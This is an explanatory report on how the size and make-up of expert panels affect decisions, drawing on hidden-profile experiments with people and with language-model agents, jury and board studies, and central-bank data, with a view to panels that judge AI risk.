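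Part of the explanation is plain chance. Suppose that everyone who holds a fact mentions it during the meeting with probability *p*, whatever the others do. An unshared fact has one holder, so it surfaces with probability *p*. A fact that all *n* members hold stays out of the discussion only if every one of them leaves it out, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It therefore surfaces with probability

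1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of three members independently mentions a fact they know with probability *p* = 0.3, a fact all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and a fact only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. The shared fact is about 2.2 times as likely to come up, even though nobody is hiding anything or favouring some facts over others.

With nine members and the same *p*, the advantage of a shared fact grows to 3.2 times. But keeping *p* the same understates the advantage in the larger panel, because nine people in a two-hour meeting each have a third of the speaking time that three would. If a member's chance of mentioning a fact shrinks in proportion, then *p* = 0.9/*n*, which is 0.3 for three members and 0.1 for nine. The advantage with nine members is then about 6.1 times.

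| | 3 members, *p* = 0.3 | 9 members, *p* = 0.3 | 9 members, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact that all members hold surfaces | 66% | 96% | 61% |
| A fact that one member holds surfaces | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Advantage of the shared fact | 2.2 times | 3.2 times | 6.1 times |
| A fact that a third of members hold surfaces | 30% | 66% | 27% |

If speaking time is fixed, a larger panel may hold more unshared facts, but its members won't mention more of them. Say each member holds one unshared fact. Three members will mention 0.9 of these facts on average (3 × 0.3), and nine members will also mention 0.9 (9 × 0.1). The cyberattack panel has a harder task because it needs all three of its unshared facts. At *p* = 0.3, its members mention all three in about one meeting out of 37. If the panel adds six colleagues who know only the shared facts, *p* falls to 0.1 and all three are mentioned in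 one meeting out of a thousand.

These figures assume that only one member knows the rare fact, however large the panel is. Tausczik and Huang, in *The Impact of Group Size on the Discovery of Hidden Profiles*, object that if a certain share of people know a fact, a larger group will contain more of them. In the last row of the table, where a third of the members know the fact, it comes up nearly as often in the panel of nine as in the panel of three, even with divided speaking time. Which assumption is better depends on the fact. A panel of 60 probably has several members who know how long a break-in takes, but it is unlikely to have several who watched the hospital's trial.

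For their version of the experiment, Tausczik and Huang recruited 836 people through an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In 55 groups of 4, 8, 16 or 32, these people discussed job candidates on a web forum. The researchers gave each common fact to three quarters of a group and each rare fact to one quarter.

| Group size | Common facts mentioned | Rare facts mentioned | Members giving the most popular answer |
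|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 58% | 52% | – |
| 16 | 89% | 75% | – |
| 32 | 98% | 91% | 57% |

The largest groups brought out nearly all the facts, but their members couldn't agree on what the facts meant. Members of groups of eight were the most likely to name the right candidate, though across all sizes only 21% of participants did. The researchers think that eight was large enough to bring out the rare facts and small enough to clear up misunderstandings. That is plausible, but their most striking comparison, in which every member of the well-informed groups of eight got the answer right, comes from just two groups. Participants also came and went as they liked, whereas panel members usually can't leave before the others arrive. About half of the participants shared at least one fact whatever the size of their group, so there was no sign of free-riding, which is reassuring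 for large panels.

The evidence on ordinary small groups leans the other way. Tausczik and Huang report that a meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues found more bias towards shared facts and worse decisions in larger groups. The meta-analysis also found that larger groups talk for longer and mention more shared facts but no more unshared ones, which is roughly what the formula predicts when only one member knows each unshared fact. But nearly all of those studies used groups of three to eight, and comparing different experiments is a weak way to isolate the effect of size. Of four experiments that directly compared groups of three or four with groups of six to eight, two found more bias in the larger groups and two found no difference. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) gave a hidden profile to groups of three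 to six strangers and found no credible effect of size.

So the formula describes a real disadvantage of size, but experiments have not measured it reliably. They provide almost no evidence about face-to-face panels of 40 or 60 members.

### What goes wrong in the discussion

Groups sometimes choose wrongly even after the crucial facts have come up, so chance can't be the whole explanation. Researchers disagree about the other causes, and a panel would need a different remedy for each.

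Some blame the way people react to shared facts. When a member mentions something her colleagues also know, they can confirm it, and she seems well informed. They respond less warmly to a fact that nobody else can vouch for, so she is less likely to bring it up again. If this is the main problem, the chair should steer the discussion towards facts that only one member knows.

Others think panels overlook such facts because members form a preference when they read the papers before the meeting, and then defend it. A penetration tester who arrived in favour of release might hear about the one-hour limit and assume the testers had good reasons for it. If so, steering the conversation would achieve little, because members would have made up their minds before they heard the new facts.

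Groups may also mention too few facts of any kind, which is a different problem from bias. If a panel has ten shared and ten unshared facts and its members mention four of each, the discussion is balanced, but twelve facts go unmentioned. If they mention all ten shared facts and eight of the unshared ones, the discussion is biased toward shared facts, but the panel is far better informed.

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011) tried to separate these causes in *Process gains in group decision making*. They compared real groups with two benchmarks. The first was the average quality of members' own choices before the discussion. The second was how well groups did under a changed procedure that removed any harm from the group process and left only the limitations of individual members. Real groups did better than the first benchmark and worse than the second, so discussion helped, though less than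 it could have. The harm seemed to come from pooling too little information rather than from favouring information everyone already had. Some groups still chose wrongly under the changed procedure, which fits the view that people hold on to their early preferences.

Repetition alone may partly explain why panels overlook what only one member knows. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), 84 participants each listened alone to a recording about four people who wanted to join a shared flat. Candidate D had six good points and two bad ones, while candidate B had three of each. For some listeners, the recording repeated B's good points several times in slightly different words. Listeners who heard no repetitions rated D at about 60 out of 100 and B at 46. With the repetitions, B drew level with D. When listeners were explicitly warned to ignore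 repetitions, B came out five points ahead. In a second experiment, D kept the lead, but it shrank by more than half.

All three members of the cyberattack panel know about the ten failed runs, and each might bring them up. By the third mention, the failures may feel like stronger evidence than at the first, although they are the same ten runs.

Members may also fail to share a fact because they have forgotten it. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for finding the best candidate and gave every characteristic a numerical rating, which left little room for differences of taste. Groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. The researchers point to members' memory as one of the limits. In the experiment by Sharika and colleagues, participants could take notes for the discussion, and 23 of 44 groups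 got the right answer, well above the usual rate. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so the notes may not be the reason.

Too little pooling of information seems to have the best support of these explanations, with stubborn preferences a close second. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better under every condition they examined. But groups that talked more tended to share less unique information, according to an account of their work in The Psychologist. Simply scheduling longer meetings therefore wouldn't necessarily help a panel, since members can easily fill the time agreeing about things they already know.

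In a later review, *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) argue that a group must discuss information more intensively and more evenly, and that its members must then process what they hear in the same way. Initial disagreement appears to help mainly with intensity, as Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) found in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*.

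### Experienced board members

Students choosing an imaginary colleague may not try very hard, and they have little practice at making decisions in groups. Coffeng and colleagues therefore ran the test with 141 paid board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. About three quarters sat on supervisory boards and the rest on managing boards. The researchers randomly assigned them to 47 groups of three and asked each group to choose a manager from three candidates.

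Candidate B was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones. A and C each had four good points and six bad ones. But every member's information sheet listed three good and three bad points for B, and four good and two bad points for each of the others. The sheets differed from the full profiles because all three members received the same bad points about B, while six of B's seven good points were split among them, two to each member. In an earlier trial, eight other board members saw the full profiles, and all eight picked B.

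Participants had ten minutes to read and memorise their sheets. They then wrote down a private preference, handed the sheets back, and had fifteen minutes to reach a unanimous decision. Five groups failed to agree. Of the other 42, eight (19%) correctly chose B, whereas choosing at random would have been right a third of the time.

The discussions mostly confirmed what a vote at the start would have decided. In 35 of the 42 groups, at least two of the three members preferred the same candidate before the discussion, and 29 of those groups (83%) chose that candidate. Five of the eight successful groups started with two members in favour of B. None of the seven groups that started with a three-way split chose B, although they had the most to discuss.

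The board members nonetheless rated their satisfaction with the process at 5.46 and their confidence in the choice at 4.99, on a scale from 1 to 7. Neither rating was related to whether the group was right. Members of an AI risk panel may be sincere when they say they had an excellent discussion, but that isn't much evidence that they reached the right conclusion.

About half of the groups used one of two procedures that organisations recommend for improving discussions. In the "advocacy decision", each member drew a card naming a candidate and had to present that candidate's strengths and weaknesses before the group weighed all three. In the "decisional balance sheet", the group marked each candidate's competencies as plus or minus in a table. Three of the 21 groups with a procedure chose B (14%), compared with five of the 21 without one (24%). Groups with a procedure took about two and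 a half minutes longer, and their members felt that they had weighed the pros and cons better.

The difference between 14% and 24% could easily be chance. With so few groups, the procedures could have done anything from lowering the success rate by about 33 percentage points to raising it by about 14, so the result rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. Whether a group got a procedure also depended on which regional meeting its members attended. The researchers weren't allowed to record the discussions, so they can't tell whether the groups never mentioned B's good points or mentioned them and then ignored them.

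Participants also had to work from memory, which made the setting harder in that respect than a real board meeting. Members of the EU's Scientific Panel can keep the evaluation report open. But the report is shared information, while what the head of IT saw at her hospital may be recorded only in her memory.

### Groups of language models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some researchers now run hidden profiles with language models instead. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) present HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth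 knows that a fire has blocked the truck. They must combine these facts to work out that both the bridge and the tunnel are useless and that everyone should drive up the hill.

People first tried three of the tasks in 24 groups of four, which discussed them in a text chat for 15 minutes. Before the discussion, 12.5% of participants chose the right option, and afterwards 38.5% did. When people received all the facts at the start, 60.4% were right. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the accuracy gap between divided and full information. About two in five people still chose wrongly when they had every relevant fact, so for people, sharing the facts solves only part of the problem.

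The researchers then tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta in groups. Each member received the shared facts and one fact that no other member had. After discussion, the agents were right 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups, but models that did better alone didn't reliably do better in groups. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

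GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, generated most of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually failed when given only their own share. This selection guaranteed a low score before discussion, but it didn't guarantee the more interesting result, that the agents failed to recover by talking.

The benchmark results suggest, but may not prove, that discussion helps smaller groups more. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points with three agents and by 0.6 with seven.

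| Agents | Tasks | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% | 34.8 |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% | 25.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% | 6.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% | 19.7 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.6 |

This test used only GPT-4.1, with five to seven tasks at every size except four agents, and groups of six gained three times as much as groups of five. The tasks also differed at each size and, more importantly, got harder as the groups grew. The instructions for writing new tasks required one private fact per agent, with every fact necessary, so seven agents had to share seven facts while three agents had to share only three. If each agent shared its fact 80% of the time, a group of three would have the full set in 51% of discussions and a group of seven in only 21%. Accuracy would fall even if the agents in the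 larger group were just as forthcoming. Few questions before a real panel require a different essential fact from every member, so the table probably exaggerates how much size reduces accuracy.

To find out what helps, the researchers compared four ways of running a discussion, using the same 18 tasks and groups of agents from two models.

| How the agents discussed the task | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
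|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure of all facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured exchange, each agent had two turns to give one or two facts relevant to the decision and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Nobody told the agents that their information differed. A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, improved from 4.3% to 74.3%.

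Milder measures helped less. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3% in ordinary discussion, 36.7% when told that others might hold different facts, and 46.7% when told to share everything they had. Asking them to be cooperative or to reason step by step made hardly any difference. They scored lower with twenty rounds of discussion than with fifteen, though with three tasks that may be noise. Making one of the four agents argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score to 49.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

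Forced disclosure almost eliminated the failures, so these agents could clearly use the facts once they had them. They failed because they didn't volunteer what they knew or ask what others knew. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a system that chooses which agent speaks next and what to ask it for. Groups using the system sometimes did better than groups whose agents had all the evidence from the start.

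How much of this applies to people is uncertain. An agent has no career to protect and no colleague it would rather not contradict, so the experiments show that a group can overlook private facts even without the social pressures that psychologists usually blame. They also let researchers test a procedure hundreds of times before trying it with experts, but they can't show how well it would work on a real panel. An agent with one private fact among a handful of shared ones doesn't have to say much before it mentions that fact, whereas nobody can make a penetration tester disclose twenty years of experience in the first round. People are also worse than these agents at using the facts once they have them, so a procedure that only brings facts out would probably help a human panel less.

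### Would a real panel do better?

A panel of experts would probably not do as badly as these groups. The participants were usually strangers with fifteen minutes to talk, whereas panel members have months, can ask for more evidence, and know roughly what each colleague specialises in. The experimenters also arranged the facts to mislead the groups, which nobody has done to a panel.

In most decisions the widely known facts probably point in the right direction, so a group that discusses only those will still do fine. The 18% in Stasser and Titus's experiment is the success rate on hidden profiles, which are questions designed so that such a group will get them wrong. It doesn't mean that committees get 82% of their decisions wrong. If one in ten of a panel's questions were a hidden profile, and its success rate on those fell from 83% to 18%, its overall accuracy would drop by 6.5 percentage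 points, which is worth avoiding but not disastrous.

On AI risk the share may be higher than one in ten. The facts all members share come largely from the developer. If it describes its successes in more detail than its doubts, those facts will look reassuring even if it never lies, and the reasons for concern will be scattered among people who happened to see something themselves. This is a guess about how the evidence reaches panels, and nobody has measured it.

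The lack of a known right answer can also make things worse. When a participant in a laboratory study connects the river and the dam, the others can see that she is right. A panel member who thinks that one-hour test runs are too short can't prove it in the same way, and a colleague who favours release can always reply that the model would have failed anyway.

Knowing who specialises in what seems to help. Tausczik and Huang cite experiments in which people shared more of their rare knowledge after learning that they were the group's only expert on it. But Coffeng and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked familiarity between members to less information sharing. Both findings can be true, because colleagues who know each other well may have a good idea of whom to ask and still assume that they already know what that person would say.

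Specialties are also an imperfect guide to who knows what. On the cyberattack panel, somebody would surely ask the penetration tester how long a break-in takes and the head of IT what a day without computers does to a hospital. But the fact the panel needs from her is that the model worked by itself for two days, which is unrelated to the expertise that got her the seat.

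## What do experiments and real committees show about the best size?

Members of a larger panel know more between them, but each has less time to explain what they know. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have compared groups of different sizes on the same task, using puzzles, simulated interest-rate decisions and mock trials. Others have studied the records of real committees, where the decisions matter more but nobody assigned the sizes at random. None of these groups judged AI risk, and few had more than 20 members.

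### Small groups in the laboratory

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) asked individuals and groups of two to five people to break a code in which ten letters stand for ten numbers. On each trial, the solvers proposed a sum in letters, such as D + D, and received the answer in letters. If the letters stand for the digits 0 to 9, an answer of CF shows that C is 1, because two single digits add up to at most 18. The solvers then proposed a hypothesis about the code and learned whether it was correct.

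Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone. This is a harder test than beating the average person, which a group could do just by including one good solver. Scientific American reported that pairs needed more trials than the larger groups and did no better than two people working separately. Groups of four and five had no advantage over groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat pairs, and even the best individuals, on a similar puzzle.

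Three therefore seems to be the best size for this task, but a panel's work is different. Anyone who hears the argument about CF can check it, so one person with the right idea can convince the others, whereas a panel member who is right about a model's abilities usually can't prove it. According to The Psychologist, the researchers themselves wanted to see whether three people are enough for other kinds of problem.

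Setting interest rates is more like judging a risk, because the evidence is noisy and nobody can prove the right answer during the meeting. Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, had 252 Berkeley students run a simulated central bank, first alone and then in groups of four or eight. Each game lasted 20 "quarters" and began with unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. At a random point in the first ten quarters, a permanent shock pushed unemployment up or down by 0.3 percentage points. The students had to spot the shock among random fluctuations of up to 0.25 points and change the interest rate in the right direction. Each quarter they scored 100 points, minus 10 for each percentage point by which unemployment or inflation missed its target, and they lost another 10 each time they changed the interest rate.

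Groups averaged 86.6 points and individuals 81.1. Groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four, partly because they had better players. When Blinder and Morgan adjusted for how well the members had played alone, the gap shrank to 1.3 points, which is equivalent to coming 0.13 percentage points closer to the inflation target every quarter. The uncertainty range for that estimate is roughly zero to about 2.7 points. Groups of four evidently gained most of the benefit of working in a group.

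The larger groups were neither quicker to react to the shock nor more likely to move the interest rate in the right direction. They changed it slightly less often, by 0.27 changes per game out of about 2.25. This saved them only 0.13 points per game in fees, so patience can explain most of their advantage only if it also helped them steer the economy better. Differences in skill between members had no effect on a group's score. In about half of the sessions, the best individual player led the group. This made no measurable difference either, although these leaders had outscored the other members by 10.8 points on average.

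Blinder and Morgan suggest several reasons why doubling the group from four to eight made so little difference. The best size might be six, which is about equally far from both. Four and eight may also be too close together for much of a difference to appear. The third reason is the most relevant to AI panels. The students all did the same job, so an eighth student added only another opinion about the same graph. In a committee of specialists, adding members probably keeps helping up to a larger size, because each can bring different experience. The eighth member of an AI panel, for example, may be the first who has run a hospital's computers.

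### Juries and grant panels

In the 1970s, the United States Supreme Court ruled that juries of fewer than twelve people were constitutional if they performed no differently from traditional juries, which gave researchers a reason to compare the two. *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size* (Saks and Marti, 1997) combined 17 studies of six- and twelve-person juries, covering 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. Nine of the studies looked at real juries and eight at mock juries.

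These studies measured consistency, meaning how often a jury reached the same verdict as most other juries in the same trial. They could not measure accuracy, because nobody knows for certain which verdicts are correct. Consistency can be measured only with mock juries, because a real trial has just one jury. Larger juries were slightly more consistent, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). Even a clear difference would not have shown that larger juries were right more often, since misleading evidence can lead all the juries to the same wrong verdict.

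Size had clearer effects on how juries worked. *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury* (Smith and Saks, 2008) reports that real juries of twelve deliberated 44 minutes longer on average than smaller ones. Members of larger juries also remembered the evidence more accurately, although only two studies had tested this. Larger juries failed to reach a verdict more often. The strongest result was that they were more likely to include someone from a minority group.

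The result about minorities follows from arithmetic. If a tenth of the population belongs to a minority, a randomly chosen jury of six has a 53% chance of including no minority members, compared with 28% for a jury of twelve. The chance of including at least two is 11% with six jurors and 34% with twelve. Smith and Saks think the chance of including at least two matters more, because a dissenter with an ally can withstand pressure from the majority much better than one who is alone. The same arithmetic applies to opinions, so if a tenth of qualified experts hold an unpopular view about AI risk, a panel of 40 chosen without regard to opinion would have a 92% chance of including at least two of them. That could make the panel better informed but could also make agreement harder to reach.

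Two later experiments provide some evidence that larger juries are more consistent. Horowitz and Bordens showed a videotaped civil trial to 567 people in juries of six or twelve. The twelve-person juries recalled more of the relevant evidence and relied less on irrelevant material, and their punitive awards varied less from jury to jury. Davis and colleagues also found that awards from six-person juries varied more, and that they were larger on average. Averaging alone accounts for some of the difference in variability. If every award were the average of what the jurors privately wanted, doubling the jury would cut the spread between juries by 29%, even if the jurors deliberated no better.

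Saks co-wrote both the meta-analysis and the article arguing for a return to twelve jurors. But Smith and Saks do mention the disadvantages of larger juries, including that a few talkative people take up more of the discussion. On balance, the evidence favours twelve over six, mainly because of how the juries deliberate, but it doesn't show that juries of twelve reach better verdicts.

Researchers have also tested whether two expert panels would give the same research grant proposals the same scores. In *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals* (2012), Fogelholm and colleagues had two panels assess the same 65 proposals. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 if the panels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they agree completely. Kappa was 0.23 after discussion, and it was also 0.23 when the researchers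 instead averaged the scores that reviewers had given beforehand.

For *"Your comments are meaner than your score"*, Pier and colleagues (2017) recruited experienced reviewers from the US National Institutes of Health for four panels that all scored the same applications. Discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced agreement between panels, partly because reviewers talked about what a given score should mean and each panel came to its own understanding.

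Neither study varied the size of the panels, but both give reason for caution in interpreting consensus. Two cyberattack panels could each begin with private estimates between 10% and 40%. After a day of discussion, one might settle on 15% and the other on 35%, and both chairs could truthfully report that their members had converged. Someone who saw only one of the reports would think the answer was much more certain than it is. Giving an important case to two panels would expose the problem, provided they had different members.

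### Forecasting a state's revenue

The most useful field study for judging AI panels is probably one about state revenue forecasts. In 26 American states, a commission has to agree on the official forecast of the state's general revenue, which frames the budget negotiations between the governor and the legislature. Most commissions have between three and nine members. Some members represent the governor, some the legislature and some the heads of independently elected agencies, and they may be Republicans, Democrats or independents. The members have different information and interests, and the state can later compare their forecast with the revenue it actually collected.

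In *Organizational Structure and the Optimal Design of Policymaking Panels*, Krause and Douglas (2013) compared the commissions' revenue forecasts from 1987 to 2008 with what the states collected. They expected size and diversity to be partial substitutes, because a commission can gather varied information from a few very different members or from a larger number of similar ones. If it is both large and diverse, its members have more trouble combining what they know, and this can outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

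The forecasts fitted this expectation. Adding diversity to a large commission reduced the accuracy of its forecasts slightly more than three times as much as removing the same amount of diversity from a small one.

In a piece for AJPS, the journal that published their study, Krause and Douglas used their estimates to sort states by the size and diversity of their commissions. Indiana, Maine, Alaska, Nevada, Kentucky and Hawaii had the best combinations. Eight states, including Florida and Michigan, had commissions that were too small and too uniform, which is the less harmful mistake. Five, including New York and Washington, had commissions that were too large and too varied. These groupings come from the statistical model, so they are not a separate test of it.

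Diversity in this study mostly means differences in who appointed the members and whose interests they represent, so the result doesn't show that adding a penetration tester to a panel of evaluation specialists would make the panel less accurate. The result applies better to the EU's Advisory Forum, which includes both companies and groups that campaign against them, than to the EU's Scientific Panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity. But a "large" commission in the study has around nine members and the Forum has 174, so applying the result to the Forum assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

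In *Diversity, consensus, and decision making*, Moyer, Szmer and colleagues (2020) used two decades of data from twelve federal appeals courts. They found that the effect of having more women and minority judges on how often judges agreed depended on the size of the court. How often judges agree is weak evidence of whether they are right.

Krause and Douglas think the trade-off can be changed. They propose longer terms, so that members come to trust one another through repeated dealings. They also propose that commissions rely only on information from their own independent staff, so that everyone works from the same figures.

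Both remedies are harder to apply to AI. A longer term gives members time to build trust, but their knowledge of the models can go out of date during it. Relying only on information from staff works if the staff can collect nearly everything that matters, as they probably can with tax receipts and employment figures. On the cyberattack panel, however, the crucial fact was something one member had seen at her own hospital. Limiting the discussion to a common file would have excluded that fact unless the staff had first asked her what she knew. An AI panel would still benefit from independent staff, because otherwise most of the common file would come from the developer.

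### Is size really the cause?

Governments choose the size of their committees, which makes evidence from real committees hard to interpret. Suppose size has no effect on accuracy. A government sends its routine cases to a committee of eight, which gets 80% of them right, and its hardest cases to a committee of 40, which gets 60% right. Comparing the two records would suggest that large committees are 20 percentage points less accurate, but the entire gap is due to the difficulty of the cases.

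Central banks show the same difficulty. In *Too Many Cooks?*, Berger and Nitsch (2010) studied the committees that set interest rates at 33 central banks between 1960 and 2006, and judged them by inflation in the following year. Inflation was lowest with medium-sized committees. The best size was five when they compared each country only with itself, before and after its committee changed size, and nine when they also compared countries with one another. In the within-country comparison, moving from a single decision-maker to five coincided with a fall in inflation of about two percentage points, from an average of 8%.

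*Too many Cooks?* (2008), an earlier version of the study, used data up to 2000 and put the best size at about seven to ten members. The published article by Berger and Nitsch (2011) put it at about five to nine. Both estimates suggest that very small committees do worse, but they don't show whether nine members is ideal or too many.

The method overstates the strength of the evidence about large committees. Berger and Nitsch fitted a curve based on the size of the committee and the square of its size, and such a curve is symmetrical around its lowest point. If the lowest point is at five members, the curve must predict the same inflation for a committee of nine as for a single governor, because both are four away from five. If the lowest point is at nine, it must predict the same inflation for a committee of 17 as for a single governor. There were few very large committees to test these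 predictions against, since an earlier survey found that only 8 of 82 central banks had committees with more than ten members.

Size and inflation may also share causes. Committees tend to be larger in larger and more varied countries, in countries with stronger democratic institutions, and at independent central banks with more staff. Any of these factors could affect inflation directly. Berger and Nitsch tried to address this by using a committee's earlier size to help isolate the effect of its current size, and the pattern remained. That makes it less likely that shared causes explain the whole result, but the method depends on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

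In the same study, committees that had to include regional representatives were associated with lower inflation, perhaps because those members brought useful local information. Including government representatives made no measurable difference. A numerical target for monetary policy seemed to help most in committees of more than fifteen, although that could be chance (*p* = 0.15). If the effect is real, a clear goal can make up for some of the disadvantages of size, but AI panels have no comparable target.

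Researchers have argued about the best size for company boards for 30 years. *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996) examined 452 large American industrial firms between 1984 and 1991. Firms with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, which is the market value of a firm divided by the book value of its assets. Yermack's earlier working paper, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, covered 792 firms and found that Tobin's Q declined with board size between four and ten directors and then levelled off. Even if size was the cause, that pattern gives no reason to expect a board of 30 to do worse than a board of ten.

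Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, doubted that size was the cause. A company's results this year affect whom it appoints to the board next year. For example, a firm in trouble might add directors with experience of rescuing companies, and then have both a large board and poor results. Using data on 6,000 firms from 1991 to 2003 and a method that takes each firm's history into account, they found that past performance partly determined board structure. After allowing for this, they found that neither the size of the board nor its independence had a causal effect on performance.

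German law provided something closer to an experiment. Since 1976, a company with between 2,000 and 10,000 employees in Germany has needed at least 12 people on its supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the managers. A company with more than 10,000 needs at least 16. Most firms just below 10,000 employees have exactly 12 directors and most just above have exactly 16, so many of the larger ones would probably have preferred fewer. A firm with 9,900 employees should otherwise be very similar to one with 10,100, so if their results differ sharply, the extra directors are the most likely explanation.

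Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023), in *Does Board Size Matter?*, found that return on assets, a firm's profit as a share of what it owns, fell by two to three percentage points at the 10,000-employee threshold for a larger board. Tobin's Q fell by about 0.20. Managers could have kept their firms just under the threshold to avoid the larger board, so Jenter and colleagues also studied the law's introduction. They grouped firms by how many employees they had shortly after the threshold was announced, when few would have had time to adjust. Returns at the affected firms fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points relative to the others.

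These effects seem very large for four extra directors, and the true ones may well be smaller. It is also unclear how the extra directors caused them. Firms with larger boards had lower profit margins, and investors reacted less favourably to their acquisition announcements. The added directors appeared busier and less experienced, but these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, part of the problem was the quality of the extra members rather than the difficulty of working in a larger group.

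The German result is compatible with Wintoki and colleagues' finding. Most firms in their data chose their own boards, and if each firm picks roughly the size it needs, differences in size won't predict differences in performance. Jenter and colleagues studied German firms that the law had forced to have larger boards than they would have chosen. The EU's Scientific Panel is more like those German firms. Every member state gets at least one expert, so the panel has at least 27 members regardless of how many the work requires. However, the panel does not run a company, and representation may justify some loss of efficiency.

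### Where the figure of twelve comes from

People who design public committees are often told to limit them to about 12 members. One source of this advice is *Effectiveness and efficiency of committee work*, a 2015 EPPI-Centre review by Sandra Oliver and colleagues for NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. The review recommends including the full range of stakeholders but warns of diminishing returns above 12 members.

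Oliver and colleagues based the figure on earlier systematic reviews, not on their own comparison of committees of different sizes. Those reviews had summarised individual studies, mainly of clinical guideline groups, research ethics committees, company and charity boards, and students in laboratories. Since Oliver and colleagues' review covers company boards, it may agree with studies like Yermack's partly because it draws on some of the same evidence.

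The figure probably goes back to *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy and colleagues, 1998), which says that a group's reliability falls quickly below about six members and that the improvements diminish above about twelve. Reliability here means that another group of the same kind would give similar answers. Like the consistency of juries, it is different from accuracy.

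It is easy to see why reliability behaves this way. Suppose each member rates many cases separately, the panel publishes the average ratings, and *r* is the correlation between the ratings of any two members. A standard formula in psychology, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the expected correlation between the average ratings of two different panels with *n* members each:

reliability = *n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

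| Members | Reliability if *r* = 0.3 | Reliability if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| 24 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 60 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between members' ratings, going from six members to twelve adds 0.12 to the reliability, and going from twelve to 24 adds 0.07. Returns diminish from the first member onwards, with no threshold at twelve. If experts agree less, the gains last longer. With a correlation of 0.1, going from twelve members to 24 still adds 0.16. Experts disagree a lot about AI risk, so on this reasoning an AI panel that collects separate ratings could justify more than twelve members. But ratings can also correlate because members share a mistake, and adding members then makes the panel's rating more consistent without correcting the mistake.

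The claim of diminishing returns became stronger as people passed it on. Diminishing returns mean that a thirteenth member still helps, but less than the twelfth. Oliver and colleagues later published a journal version, *Effective and efficient committee work*. ANZSOG's *Six ways to make committees more effective and efficient* (2018) summarised it for public managers, describing it as a synthesis of 37 systematic reviews and 12 theoretical models. According to that summary, groups of six to twelve tend to perform better than both smaller and larger groups, and committees above twelve become unwieldy. That would mean a thirteenth member makes the committee worse. This may be true of a committee that has to talk everything through, especially online, but the arithmetic of reliability supports only diminishing returns.

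Twelve is a sensible but rough rule of thumb for the size of a single discussion group. A panel that collects ratings by email from 40 people still follows it if they discuss the ratings in groups of eight.

### Which of these tasks resemble judging AI risk?

| Study | Task | Sizes compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughlin and colleagues | Breaking a letter code | 1 to 5 | Three, four and five did equally well and beat pairs |
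| Blinder and Morgan | Simulated interest-rate decisions | 4 and 8 | Eight scored 1.3 points more out of 100, possibly by chance |
| Saks and Marti | Jury trials | 6 and 12 | Twelve deliberated longer and hung more often, with no clear gain in consistency |
| Krause and Douglas | State revenue forecasts | Mostly 3 to 9 | Diversity cost more accuracy on large panels than its absence did on small ones |
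| Berger and Nitsch | Controlling inflation | 1 to more than 20 | Inflation was lowest with about five to nine |
| Yermack | Running large US companies | Boards as firms chose them | Smaller boards went with higher market value |
| Wintoki and colleagues | Running US companies | Boards as firms chose them | No causal effect of size |
| Jenter and colleagues | Supervising German companies | 12 and 16 | Profits were lower with the larger board |
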